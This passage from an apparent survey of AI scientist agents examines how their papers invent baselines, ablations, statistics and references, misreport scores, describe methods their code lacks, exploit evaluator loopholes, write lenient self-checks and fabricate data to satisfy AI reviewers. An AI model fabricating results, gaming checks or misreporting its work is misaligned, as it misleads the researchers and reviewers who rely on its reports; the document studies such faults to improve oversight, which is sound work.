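Another Kimi Code paper, UniSched, is about how an operating system should assign tasks to processors on computers with a newer type of add-on memory. Zhang and colleagues give it as their example of an agent reporting baselines it never ran. They don't identify those baselines in their longer description of the paper, so it's unclear how much of the comparison was affected.

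An invented baseline can do as much damage as an invented result for the new method, because the improvement is the difference between the two. A checker can catch one by looking for the program, result file and log behind each row of the results table. If a baseline has none of these, the claim is unsupported and the fault is *caught with artifacts*.

Researchers often copy a baseline's score from an earlier publication, which is acceptable if they say so. A checker who didn't know this would wrongly flag the score as invented. A checker could also wrongly accept a baseline because code for it exists, although the agent may never have run that code, as with The AI Scientist-v2's temperature scaling.

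UniSched had other problems that non-experts would find harder to catch. The code that sorted tasks into types had bugs in how it used the processor's performance counters, which are *caught only with expert knowledge*. The result files also recorded migrations where the paper's description of the method suggested there should be none. A non-expert could catch that if the agent had written "no migrations occurred", but working it out from how the method operates takes an expert.

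### Small experiments and abandoned plans

An experiment is underpowered when it is too small to support a conclusion. Zhang and colleagues applied this label to papers that used, for example, one small dataset where the field expects several, one model size where it expects a range, or a single run of an experiment whose results vary by chance. They also applied it to papers described in their own text as pilot studies with limited evidence.

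Codex wrote many such pilots. One paper tested an idea on a single version of CLIP, a model that links images with text, and a single collection of small pictures. Codex invented very little, and Zhang and colleagues think this is partly because it attempted so little. A lack of computing power doesn't seem to explain the weak experiments. When they repeated Codex's work in eight of the areas on much faster hardware, its average score from the reviewers with files fell from 4.50 to 4.26.

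A non-expert can count datasets, models and runs but doesn't know how many the field expects, so an underpowered experiment is usually *caught only with expert knowledge*. If the agent draws a broad conclusion from such an experiment, such as that a method works for images in general, the gap between the conclusion and the evidence is *caught from the paper alone*. An experiment honestly presented as a pilot makes no false claim, so it would rightly pass a claim-by-claim review, but passing wouldn't make it worth publishing.

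The agents also abandoned experiments they had planned. Each agent wrote a list of experiments before it started. Kimi Code planned the most, an average of 13.2 per paper, but spent the least time on the whole project, about four hours. Claude Code planned 10.6 and took 13 hours, while Codex planned 5.7 and took just under seven hours.

An agent can reasonably drop a planned experiment, since plans often turn out to be unrealistic. If the agent describes the dropped experiment as if it had run it, the false claim is *caught with artifacts*. If it leaves the experiment out of the paper, the flaw is *missed because no claim states the flaw*. In that case, a non-expert could use the plan to mark which experiments have results, but an expert would have to judge whether the missing ones matter.

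All three agents also tended to compare their methods with old baselines, even when their own literature reviews mentioned newer ones. This too is *missed because no claim states the flaw*, but reviewers would catch it if they asked of every paper whether the newest competing method in the text also appears in the results table, which anyone can check.

### The integrity checklist in the hands of non-experts

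Zhang and colleagues themselves checked only integrity, meaning whether the results and references are genuine, and left novelty to the AI reviewers. They argue that people can settle questions of integrity by checking files, whereas novelty is subjective, and that conferences tell reviewers not to reject a paper only because it lacks novelty.

The AI reviewers had a checklist for integrity. Its main items are below, with a judgement of whether non-experts could follow them.

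| Check | Could a non-expert do it? |
|---|---|
| Every number in the tables matches the result files. | Yes, though it is tedious and a program could do much of it. |
| The experiment code exists. | Yes. |
| The logs show real training. | Yes, after seeing a genuine log for comparison. |
| The code does what the paper describes. | Only for simple points, such as the number of runs. |
| The figures come from the real results. | Usually, by finding the plotting code and the file it reads. |
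| Every reference exists, with the right title, authors and venue. | Yes. |

Most of these checks take patience more than expertise. The main exception is the fourth, which covers many of the worst faults, including some mismatches between method and code that auditors have found in other systems. Because of DU-VPT, the first check should also cover which program wrote the result file and whether that program measured anything.

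It's uncertain how well people would catch these faults in practice. The two human inspectors worked together and could see the AI reviews, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the inspectors disagreed or raised a false alarm. But they have released all 117 papers with the code, logs and their findings, so someone could give non-experts the same folders and checklist and count how many of the known faults they find.

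### Side experiments that never took place

The checks on numbers mostly concern tables, but agents also invent things in the surrounding text. In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025) describe such inventions in papers by their own system at the University of Tokyo. Jr. AI Scientist starts from one published paper and its code, tries changes until its results beat the original, then writes a paper about the improvement. Claude Code does the programming and the writing.

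The developers had the system write 18 papers, six from each of three starting papers. They chose one from each set and compared it with the code and results. They were well qualified to do so, since members of the team had written two of the three starting papers. The selected papers cited no nonexistent works and used no method that leaked test data. The developers' notes in the margins list many smaller faults, including these:

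| What the system wrote | What the developers found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| It also tried a second way of scoring images. | It never ran this experiment. | Caught with artifacts |
| The results are averages over three runs, and the improvements are statistically significant. | It ran the experiment once. | Caught with artifacts |
| Removing one step makes no difference, because other steps already do its job. | The full method never used that step, so both rows of the table describe the same experiment. | Caught with artifacts |
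| A figure compares two versions of the method. | The figure has only one of them. | Caught from the paper alone |
| A pair of charts reveals a dramatic change. | The change is small and hard to see. | Caught from the paper alone |
| The method beats the baseline at every setting. | The paper has no baseline results for the other settings. | Caught from the paper alone |

The claim about three runs came with made-up p-values and confidence intervals. The step that made no difference is harder to catch. A careful reader would notice that the two rows have identical scores, but the system gave a plausible explanation for this, and only the code shows that the explanation is wrong.

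Readers who check only the main table would miss most of these faults. Miyai and colleagues observe that invented results tend to appear in the ablations and the analysis, where even human reviewers may not notice them. The way the system writes papers probably contributes to this. Software turns the ablation results into tables automatically, which greatly reduced copying errors, but the agent writes the surrounding text itself, so a reader who checks only the tables is checking the more reliable part.

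The sentences are also easy to believe. A claim that "we also experiment with" another scoring method contains no number to look up, and it describes an extra test that a conscientious researcher would plausibly run. The main result would stand even if the claim were false, so a busy reviewer has little reason to check it.

A claim-by-claim review should do better, because a checker would get that sentence on its own and have to find the run behind it. But the splitter has to list the sentence as a claim first, and a passing remark in the middle of a paragraph is easy to leave out. It would help to list every experiment the text mentions, however briefly, and match each one to a run.

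A checker can look for misread figures without any files by writing down what the chart shows before reading the caption. This makes a missing comparison obvious. Whether a change counts as "dramatic" is more subjective, and some non-experts would probably defer to the text.

Other false results would pass all of these checks. In one task, the system had to tell pictures of familiar things from pictures of unfamiliar ones. The standard test program feeds in the pictures in batches that are either all familiar or all unfamiliar. During development, the system often wrote code that adjusted each picture's score using the rest of its batch, which let information about the right answer into the score. The improvement would match the logs, and the code could match the description. Miyai and colleagues say that human experts would spot the mistake immediately, but a non-expert would have no reason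 to object, so it is *caught only with expert knowledge*.

### Inventions prompted by reviewers

Jr. AI Scientist revises its drafts in response to comments from an AI reviewer. When the reviewer complained that a paper had too few ablations, the system often made some up, and the paper's score improved. The developers told it not to invent data, but it still did. It invented less when they gave it a detailed, well-organised summary of the real results, but it didn't stop completely.

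A high score from an AI reviewer did not rule out invented results. For one of the starting papers, the developers chose a version that the reviewer had scored at 6 over versions scored at 6.25 and 6.5, which they found contained more invented numbers and claims.

A claim-by-claim review could also lead to invented results if the system sees the checkers' verdicts. When an agent learns that a claim is unsupported, it can run the missing experiment, withdraw the claim or invent the evidence, and inventing it takes the least work. Checkers should therefore compare each new draft with the previous one and accept an added result only if a new run produced it.

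## A claim-by-claim audit of 75 papers from five systems

The closest thing so far to a claim-by-claim review of AI scientist papers is an audit that Google Cloud AI Research published in May 2026, together with its own AI scientist system, ScientistOne. Both follow a principle that Meng and colleagues call Chain-of-Evidence, which requires every claim to have a recorded link to evidence that supports it. Programs and language models checked the papers, and people reviewed most of the faults they flagged. Non-experts took no part, so what they could have caught is again a matter of judgement.

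The audit applies the principle only to each paper's headline score, references and method section, and to whether the solution follows the task's rules. It doesn't check the other numbers, the conclusions or whether a cited work supports the sentence that cites it.

### Five systems and five tasks

Each system wrote three papers on each of five problems in computer systems research. In the Cloudcast problem, for example, each system had to write a program that copies data between cloud providers as cheaply as possible. An official program, the evaluator, scores every solution. Anyone with the evaluator can measure a paper's main result again, which makes these papers unusually easy to audit, since most research has no equivalent.

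All five systems used the same language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the differences between them come mostly from the software around it.

| System | Headline score reproduced | Solution broke task rules | References that don't exist | Method section matches code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
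| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

The scores cover only 12 papers per system because they leave out one task, where results depend on the speed of the computer. With so few papers, a score of 12 out of 12 is compatible with a true rate of about 74%, and the gap between ScientistOne and DeepScientist could easily be due to chance.

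A system that does well on one check can do badly on another. DeepScientist reported nearly all its headline scores correctly but made up a fifth of its references, while The AI Scientist-v2 invented no references but got most of its headline scores wrong. A reviewer who checked only one type of claim and trusted the rest on that basis would often be wrong.

### Re-running the solution

A language model finds the headline score in the paper. A program then runs the submitted solution through the evaluator five times and compares the average with that score. It allows a difference of 1%, or more if the results vary a lot from run to run.

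In a paper on Prism, a task about sharing graphics processors among several language models, The AI Scientist-v2 reported a score of 25.39, but the solution it had chosen scored 22.79 (higher is better). Meng and colleagues found the 25.39 in the ablation summary, as the score of a version of the method with one component removed. The part of the system that writes the paper receives results from every stage of the search, and it used a number from the wrong stage.

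The same thing happened in three more of the system's papers, with errors of 56%, 17% and 4.7%. Meng and colleagues call this cherry-picking, but the 4.7% error made the result look worse than it was, so some of the errors may be due to confusion.

The wrong score is *caught with artifacts* if the checker looks up the score of the chosen solution. A checker who instead searched the files for "25.39" would find it and might stop there, although the word "ablation" in the file's name is a good clue to the error.

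Agents seem to take numbers from the wrong place much more often than they make them up. Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers from papers by newer agents and found 53 that the files didn't support. 47 of the 53 were in the files but belonged to something else. For instance, agents had reported a standard deviation as an average, or a baseline's result as their own method's.

A tool that finds the matching results would help a lot here. Alfaqeeh and colleagues showed their annotators each number in its sentence, next to the three closest matches from the result files. Two annotators gave the same label to 45 of 48 numbers, although both were authors of the study and one had corrected four labels after a review against the written rules. The team also wrote a program that certifies numbers automatically. It was right about 78 of the 85 numbers it certified, but it left most numbers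 uncertified, and most of those were fine too. A non-expert using such a program should treat an uncertified number as unchecked.

ScientistOne makes this easier by linking each number it writes to a line of the experiment log. In its 15 papers, 627 of 639 numbers matched their lines, and most of the 12 failures were false alarms, such as the memory size of a graphics card. A non-expert could use these links to check a number in seconds, but would still have to look at what the line describes, because the automatic comparison accepts a 5% difference and doesn't establish that the line comes from the right run.

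The one DeepScientist paper that failed the score check has a different fault. Cloudcast scores are costs, so lower is better. The system relabelled the cost as "utility" and wrote that higher is better, which made a cost of 1035.1, the worst result in the comparison, look like the best. A non-expert with the task description would see, without re-running the code, that the aim is to reduce cost. The flaw is therefore *caught with artifacts* if the artifacts include that description, but without it the new label hides the problem.

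AutoResearchClaw made a cruder mistake of this kind when it replaced a task's measure with its own. It reported a score of 1,538,006.69, although scores on that task run from 0 to 1. The paper is internally consistent, so only a reader who knows the scale would notice the error.

Small discrepancies are harder to interpret. Of the 22 score errors that people confirmed in the audit, nine were differences of less than 5% between the printed score and the new one, and all nine favoured the system. One would expect this if systems tend to report their luckier runs, but in any single paper such a gap looks like ordinary variation. A non-expert reviewing one paper would probably let it pass, and an expert might too.

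A non-expert could compare a printed score with the result files unaided, but would need someone to package the evaluator before they could re-run anything. They would also need to know how to interpret a crash. Five of AutoResearchClaw's 15 solutions crashed because they relied on helper files that weren't submitted with them. The right answer for these is "can't tell", since the original results may have been genuine.

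### Broken task rules

A language model reads each solution's code five times to check whether it exploits the evaluator instead of solving the task. A solution counts as a violation if the model flags it in at least three of the five readings.

Ten of the 11 violations came from The AI Scientist-v2, and most of them weren't really cheating. Its solutions themselves called the evaluator to try many settings, which the rules forbid. But the auditors had put a call to the evaluator in the system's starting code, and the instructions for its tuning stage were to test several settings. The system was built for training neural networks, and the auditors had to rewrite many of its prompts before it produced valid solutions. Meng and colleagues therefore advise leaving it out of comparisons on this check and on the match between method and code.

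Its scores also call for some caution, because the auditors changed how the system picks its final solution. In all 15 runs, under the new rule the system picked a different algorithm from the one it had written about, and the auditors didn't have it rewrite the papers. They still consider the score check valid for this system, but a paper's printed score may sometimes differ from the new one because the solution has changed.

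The remaining violation occurred in a task to rearrange a table so that neighbouring rows begin with the same text, which lets a language model reuse earlier work. AI-Researcher's solution moved values under the wrong column headings, which ruins the table. The evaluator checks only the number of rows and characters, so it gave the solution a good score.

DeepScientist used the same trick. Only two of the five judges flagged it, so it doesn't appear in the results. The paper also passed the score check, because its score was reproducible. ScientistOne used the trick in one paper, which only one judge flagged. Meng and colleagues disclose both cases, but the table would be more accurate with a 1 instead of a 0 for each of these systems.

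A majority vote is a poor rule when missing a flawed paper is worse than checking a paper again. If one flag had been enough to send a paper to an expert, the experts would have received only five more papers from AutoResearchClaw, DeepScientist and ScientistOne combined, including both that the majority vote missed. A one-flag rule would also make sense for a group of non-experts.

Non-experts could enforce simple bans unaided. If the rules forbid calling the evaluator, they could find most violations by searching for `from evaluator import`. They probably couldn't find the column trick by reading the code. A small tool that compared each column before and after would make it obvious, but someone would have to think of that comparison first. Non-experts couldn't be expected to discover a loophole that nobody has listed.

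A review of the text alone would also miss the column trick. A paper rarely includes a claim that the data were kept intact, so the flaw is *missed because no claim states the flaw* unless reviewers ask of every paper, "Does the solution obey the task rules?"

### Looking up every reference

The audit software searches for each reference in several academic databases, and people confirm the ones it can't find. DeepScientist's rate is high because it wrote its references from memory. Its instructions were to retrieve them from databases, but the logs of all 15 papers show that it never did. One invented reference is to a paper by "Smith, J. and Doe, A.", generic names that should make even a non-expert suspicious.

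This is the check that non-experts could best do unaided, because it requires no knowledge of the field. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) describes how its authors checked suspicious references by hand. They looked for each cited paper by its link or identifier if it had one, and otherwise by its title. They called a reference invented if they found nothing, or if the closest paper differed in at least two important details, such as the title and the authors.

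Counting invented references requires a written rule, because the count depends on the rule used. All three of AutoResearchClaw's faulty references are the same entry, which wrongly gives the title of a real 2013 paper as "SGD with Momentum". The authors, year and conference fit the real paper. Under the two-detail rule, the entry would count as real, and AutoResearchClaw would have no invented references. *CiteAudit* (2026) uses a stricter rule, under which a reference can fail if one important detail is clearly wrong.

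Software can speed up the search for suspicious citations, but its results need checking. Badalova and Mayr (2026) tried five tools in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* and found them useful as early warnings but limited by errors in reading the references, incomplete records and gaps in the databases.

The audit doesn't cover references that exist but don't support the sentences that cite them, although ScientistOne uses a language model to check, during writing, whether the abstract of the cited work fits the claim. A non-expert could make the same comparison if the claim is plain, but may need an expert if it concerns a technical result that appears only in the body of the cited paper.

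### Comparing the method section with the code

Language models also compare the method section with the submitted code to decide whether both describe the same algorithm. This check found the most faults. Leaving out The AI Scientist-v2, Meng and colleagues count 95 mismatches in 25 papers. In about half of the mismatches, a component described in the paper was missing from the code or only partly implemented. In another 37, the code used a fundamentally different kind of algorithm.

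A Cloudcast paper by ScientistOne is the clearest example. It described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" that used a search guided by a language model, but the code was a fixed procedure for choosing routes and never called a language model. It was the only one of ScientistOne's 15 papers to fail the check. *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026), a post on Google's research site, uses the same phrase to illustrate what was wrong with the competing systems, although it appeared in ScientistOne's own paper. AI-Researcher had made much the same claim.

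ScientistOne does use language models to search for good algorithms, so it may have confused how it found the solution with how the solution works. Either way, a reader of the paper would get the wrong idea of the method.

The flaw is *caught with artifacts*, and a non-expert could catch it unaided. A program that uses a language model has to load one or contact a service that runs one, and a checker can search the code for this without understanding how it chooses the routes. This helps non-experts because the most common kind of algorithm mismatch was a claim about learning or language models that had no basis in the code.

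Non-experts could also check many details with a tool that puts each sentence of the method next to the code that supposedly implements it. For example, DeepScientist described a safeguard with a 2.0 GB memory threshold, but the code contained only a trivial check for overflow. Other mismatches are *caught only with expert knowledge*. AI-Researcher wrote that it used iterated local search, but the code used simulated annealing. Both methods improve a solution through repeated small changes, so a non-expert who saw such changes in the code would probably accept the description.

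A correct score is weak evidence that a paper describes its method correctly. In one AutoResearchClaw paper, the printed score was within 3% of the new score, but the code had none of the three techniques the system described. The part of AutoResearchClaw that writes the paper has no access to how the solution works, so it makes up a method from the experiment records.

The figures for this check are the least certain in the audit. People confirmed only a sample of the mismatches, and nobody measured how many the language models missed. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collected 92 real mismatches between published papers and their code, and the best of 22 models found only 46.7% of them. The models had particular trouble when papers left out important parts of the code. That test was harder in some ways, since the models had to search whole repositories, but it suggests that a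 clean result is only weak evidence that a paper matches its code.

*Scientist One*, an undated abstract on Google's research site, reports an audit of 60 papers from four systems, with results quite different from those of the 75-paper audit. Only seven of ScientistOne's 15 papers matched their code, and no other system had more than two that did. The systems may have changed between the two audits, or the check may have become more lenient.

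### Papers that pass and still get rejected

The auditors also built ScientistOne, the system that did best, and designed it to meet the standard the audit measures. This matters more for the judgements about rules and methods than for the scores and references, which leave little room for opinion. The auditors have published ScientistOne's papers and solution code, so outsiders can repeat the checks on them.

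Passing the audit didn't make a paper good. ScholarPeer, an automated reviewer, accepted only six of ScientistOne's 15 papers. That was still three times as many as for any other system. Its most frequent complaints about the five systems' papers were that they lacked comparisons with published methods and didn't test the solution as part of a complete system. A claim-by-claim review would usually miss both faults. (ScholarPeer is a weak judge of quality, however. It runs on the same language model that wrote the papers, and some of the same researchers developed it.)

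Exaggeration was another reason for rejection. Three ScientistOne papers on the same task received scores of 1, 3 and 8 out of 10. Meng and colleagues attributed the low scores to phrases such as "near-optimal", which their software doesn't check because there is no number to compare. A non-expert could do better than the audit here by asking what the best possible result is and how close the solution comes to it. If the paper doesn't say, the claim is unsupported, and the flaw is *caught from the paper alone*. A claim of "sub-millisecond latency" above a table that shows 7.9 milliseconds is caught the same way.

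### Reading the code and running it

In September 2026, Shen and colleagues published ReAgent, the software they tested on the 96 AutoSOTA repositories. It looks for the code behind each claim and also tries to repeat the experiments.

Only 33 of the repositories reproduced their reported results. Many experiments couldn't run properly because of missing data or broken code, so the other 63 results may still be correct. In one repository, the file that should have held a trained model was a web page. ReAgent could run only part of the experiment and got a score of 30.66 instead of 32.24, and it recorded the claim as blocked rather than wrong.

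Eight of the 33 repositories reproduced the right number with code that didn't match the description. Anyone who only re-ran the experiments would have passed all eight, but ReAgent caught seven by reading the code. The most common mismatch across all the repositories was a method that differed substantially from its description. In one case, the system credited an improvement to one way of adding information to the data, but the code used another. A non-expert would probably need an expert's help to see that the two techniques differ.

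ReAgent, a tool built for this task, reached the right verdict on both the code and the results for 71% of the repositories. Codex, a general coding agent, did so for 35% with the same files and the same language model. But even ReAgent is wrong too often for non-experts to accept its verdicts without looking at the evidence it cites.

### The same faults in newer agents

Stronger language models have reduced these faults but not eliminated them. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had nine agents write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers. Scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, proposed the questions. The agents had the integrity rules in advance, but 114 of the 135 papers they wrote broke at least one. The text didn't match the code in 90 papers, and the numbers contradicted the recorded evidence in 85.

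GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents never passed. A single failed item was enough to fail a paper. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the papers again. It passed 12, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six of the same 30, but it ranked the groups of agents in the same order.

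A non-expert could catch many of these faults. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe one paper that reports 400 passes through the training data when the logs show 320, and another that reports ten repetitions when the agent had run nine. Both faults are *caught with artifacts*, because a non-expert who has the artifacts can find them by counting.

Checkers should do the counting themselves, though, and start from the original plan. Claude Fable 5 wrote a program to confirm that its experiments were complete, and the program reported 41 out of 41. But the model had built the list of 41 from the experiments it had scheduled, and it had accidentally left four planned experiments off the schedule. Lee and colleagues found similarly lenient self-checks in 58 of the 64 runs they inspected by hand.

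None of the 21 papers that passed the integrity check met all the conditions that the scientists had set for a successful follow-up.

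## Two agent papers graded by the authors of the original studies

An accurate paper can still be poor research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues describe two papers in which AI agents seem to have reported their results honestly. The team read the code and the language model's raw output and found no misrepresented data, and the agents supplied code to reproduce their results. Helper agents misreported results five times, but the main agent, which had been told to double-check their work, caught the errors before the final draft. Researchers who had spent months on the same questions still rejected both papers.

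The faults in these papers are hard to catch with a claim-by-claim review. Most of them are in how the agents designed the research and what they concluded from it, and a checker can't find those by looking in a log.

### The set-up

Kirgis and colleagues call their method a shadow evaluation. They took a research question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine learning conference. An agent wrote a paper on each question, and the original authors graded it as they would a conference submission. Because the original papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't find the answers online. The graders knew the subject far better than most conference reviewers, whose decisions depend partly on luck. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the results suggested that a second round of reviewing would reject about half of the accepted ones.

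Both agents ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the language model, a separate budget for graphics processors and full web access. People stepped in to fix a software bug, extend the deadline from five days to six and ask for a more readable draft.

One question, from researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute and their co-authors, was whether a language model's personality can be broken down into traits and controlled through its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The agent trained a model on text with one trait, such as formality, and subtracted the original weights from the new ones. The difference is a "direction" for that trait, which the agent could compare or combine with others.

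The other question, from a team that included researchers at the University of Toronto, was about TabPFN and similar models, which read labelled rows of a table and predict the labels of new rows without further training. If the new rows differ from the labelled ones, accuracy can drop without anyone noticing. The agent had to design an alarm that detects such drops without access to the correct labels and ignores harmless changes in the data.

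| | Persona paper | Detector paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

The reviewers did find things to like. The literature reviews impressed them, and the agents' first ideas resembled their own early approaches.

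### A repeat run and the study's limits

To test whether the agent software was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. The agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying ideas, and had little left for testing the best one properly. It found a real dataset whose contents had changed, whereas the first agent had relied mostly on artificial changes. But it made no new contribution either, and an AI reviewer kept rejecting its drafts.

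Two questions are far too few to estimate how often agents fail at open-ended research, and the models tested are no longer the newest. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test in which neither Claude Fable 5.2 nor GPT-6.2 Astra met the research group's standard for an employee. However, that test used Epoch's own work tasks, which may need different skills.

The reviewers weren't blind, either. They knew that an AI had written the papers, had already answered the questions in their own way, and are co-authors of the study. David Africa, who reviewed the persona paper, commented that it missed the point of his team's paper, though he said he wouldn't put this in a real review. Some members of the core team are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. These are reasons for caution about the exact scores. They matter less for the individual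 criticisms, because other experts can judge whether those are right. For now, they can do this only for the persona paper, since the agent's detector paper and its detailed logs aren't public yet.

### Traits, measures and training data

The agent studied five traits: formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical. Africa objected that they looked hand-picked and would have preferred a list with some basis, such as the five personality dimensions that psychologists use. This poor choice is *caught only with expert knowledge*, because "We study five traits" is true and a non-expert has no particular reason to expect a different five. Africa also observed that the results didn't extend to a larger set of ten traits. If the agent made a general claim about personality traits, a checker with the ten-trait results could reject it, so that part is *caught from the paper alone*.

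His next criticism was that the main measure might be circular. The agent trained the model on text typical of a trait, then scored the trait by counting how many of the model's words came from a list of words typical of it. For example, a model trained on formal letters might learn to write "hereby" and "pursuant", which would raise its formality score even if it used those words in insults.

A non-expert can follow that argument, but may not think of it. "The formality score rose" matches the result file and "we score formality with a word list" matches the code, so both claims pass. The doubtful claim is that the method controls the trait. A checker who is given that claim and the definition of the score could ask whether the score might rise without the trait getting stronger. If the checker is given both, the flaw is *caught from the paper alone*, but this is a borderline case. An expert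 would still have to decide how serious the flaw is, because the agent also used language models to judge some of the runs.

Africa also found that the training texts, which the agent had written itself or had the model generate, were few and poorly justified. Only an expert could say how many would be enough, as with the size of any experiment. The lack of justification is *missed because no claim states the flaw*.

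The small amount of data may have undermined one of the more interesting results. Other researchers have found that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. The agent trained a model only on the style of such answers and reported that the misbehaviour didn't spread. Africa suspected that this result was largely due to the training data, since emergent misalignment is difficult to produce. A non-expert would see no misbehaviour in the scores and confirm the claim. The possibility that the training was too weak to show anything is *caught only with expert knowledge*.

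The same goes for a missing comparison. The agent compared its trait directions with random ones, but Africa wanted it to also compare them with a direction from training on ordinary instructions. That would help show how much of the pattern was related to personality.

His broadest objection was that he couldn't see what the method was for. The agent had found, and openly reported, that changing the weights worked no better in a fair comparison than activation steering, which adjusts the signals inside a model while it runs. A claim-by-claim review would only confirm that statement, so the lack of a purpose is *missed because no claim states the flaw*.

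### From a few failed signals to none

The agent behind the detector paper tested several signals from inside the model, such as how strongly the model draws on each labelled example. None gave a better alarm than methods that ignore the model's internals. The agent concluded that no internal signal would help. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

Non-experts are well placed to notice this one, because they don't need to know what the signals are to see that a few failures can't rule out every alternative. The flaw is *caught from the paper alone* if the splitter keeps the general wording and includes the list of signals tested. If the splitter shortens the claim to "internal signals didn't help", it will probably pass. (Nguyen's own experience is that these particular signals don't work, so the narrower claim was probably correct.)

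The agent recommended a different test that uses only the model's predictions, but Nguyen couldn't work out exactly what it was. The main text describes an alarm based on the suitability filter, a method by Pouget and colleagues, while an appendix describes a threshold on how far the model's confidence has dropped. A non-expert who read both passages could tell that the procedures differ, so the contradiction is *caught from the paper alone*. In a claim-by-claim review, though, the two passages might go to different reviewers.

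On either reading, other people had already done the work. The threshold is a method by Guillory and colleagues, and Pouget and colleagues tested the other version, among other things. This is *caught with a literature search*, which is easier than usual because the agent names the suitability filter. But the checker would have to read beyond the abstract to learn that Pouget and colleagues had already tried confidence as the signal.

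The recommended test also beat two published detectors, but the agent compared them only on artificial data. On real data, the test's score dropped from 0.76 to 0.60, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. If the agent claimed to beat existing detectors without mentioning the artificial data, a checker could object using the results tables, so this too is *caught from the paper alone*. Nguyen also asked why the agent had written its own version of one of the detectors when the original code is public. A non-expert could find the public code, but would need help running both versions to check whether the agent's was a fair copy.

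A checker could find another mismatch by reading the original research question. The question required a detector that relies on how these particular models work and would be worse or impossible with an ordinary model. The agent's recommended test needs only predictions and confidence scores, which most classifiers provide. If the artifacts include the question, this mismatch is *caught with artifacts*, and finding it takes no knowledge of the field. A checker could make a similar comparison with the persona question, which lists three things the agent should produce.

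Both papers also ran over the nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review. A non-expert could notice this by counting pages, but a claim-by-claim review would miss it because no claim in a paper is about its length.

### The same criticisms from an AI reviewer

While working, each agent could send its draft to an AI reviewer that saw only the paper and the conference's review form. In its final reviews, the AI reviewer made most of the same criticisms as the experts.

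| Expert's criticism | AI reviewer's version |
|---|---|
| The agent seems to have hand-picked the traits. | The agent chose traits that have little in common, which is the easiest case. |
| The measure may be circular. | How can a fixed word list measure verbosity rather than topic? |
| The training data are small and poorly justified. | After training on a harmless tone, finding no harmful actions is true almost by definition. |
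| A few failed signals don't prove that none would work. | Six hand-designed statistics can't establish that there is no advantage. |
| Other people had already published the method. | The method is off-the-shelf and mostly confirms what people already thought. |

So these flaws leave traces in the text, but non-experts may still miss them because they haven't read nearly as much machine learning research as a language model has.

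It's also unclear how good the AI reviewer was. It accepted no drafts in fifteen rounds of revision, but both papers were bad, and as Kirgis and colleagues point out, a reviewer that rejects everything would have done equally well. The AI reviewer was still too lenient, mostly giving a "weak reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright.

The larger problem was that the agents weighed the reviews poorly. The reviews listed the faults that the experts considered most damaging, such as the hand-picked and artificial data, among many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. The agents also gave too much weight to the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, the most lenient of their tools, which had recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents cited that recommendation in their final reports.

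### Flags without a ranking

A claim-by-claim review would produce the same kind of list. Each checker sees one claim and doesn't know how much of the paper depends on it. Nguyen complained that the detector paper used two symbols for accuracy and that it generalized from a few signals to all of them. Each complaint would be one line on a list of flags, but correcting the symbols would change nothing else in the paper, while dropping the generalization would remove one of its main contributions.

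Non-experts could do some of the ranking. Before the checking starts, the splitter could mark the claims that the main result depends on. Someone could then cross out each flagged claim and see what remains of the abstract. They could also rank a flaw in a measure higher, because it affects every result that uses the measure. If the word lists don't measure traits, the agent has much less evidence that it could control them.

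This works less well for choices of data. "We study five traits" is still true however much is crossed out, and only an expert can say whether five other traits would have given a different answer. It would be sensible to send an expert every flag about the choice of data, measure or comparison, even if the checker thought it was minor. The expert would get some trivial questions but would also see the serious ones.

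### How caveats clear the flags

The agents mostly responded to criticism by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. By the end, the AI reviewer complained about a 40-line block of hedging in the persona paper, in which the agent argued with imaginary reviewers. Africa wrote that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". Nguyen praised the detector paper's honesty and thorough account of its limitations, but still gave it the lowest possible score.

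A claim-by-claim review could encourage agents to narrow their claims. If the checker flags "no internal signal can work" as unsupported, the agent can clear the flag by changing the sentence to "none of the six signals we tested worked," which is supported. The checker would be right to accept the new version. After enough rounds, every claim might pass, although the research would be no better and the paper would report very little.

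Reviewers could keep the list of claims from the first draft and check whether the agent later withdrew or weakened the important ones. If it did so for most of them, an expert should decide whether what remains is worth publishing. Sometimes it will be, since a careful negative result can be useful.

The agents had time to try something more ambitious. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The detector agent gave up on all six of its approaches within 14 hours, with about 110 hours left before the original deadline, and never tried a fundamentally different one. Both left more than half of their language-model budget unspent. A non-expert could find this in the plans and logs, but in a claim-by-claim review it is *missed because no claim states the flaw*. The non-expert would also need an expert to judge whether another approach was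 likely to work.

### Overstated results in Epoch AI's test

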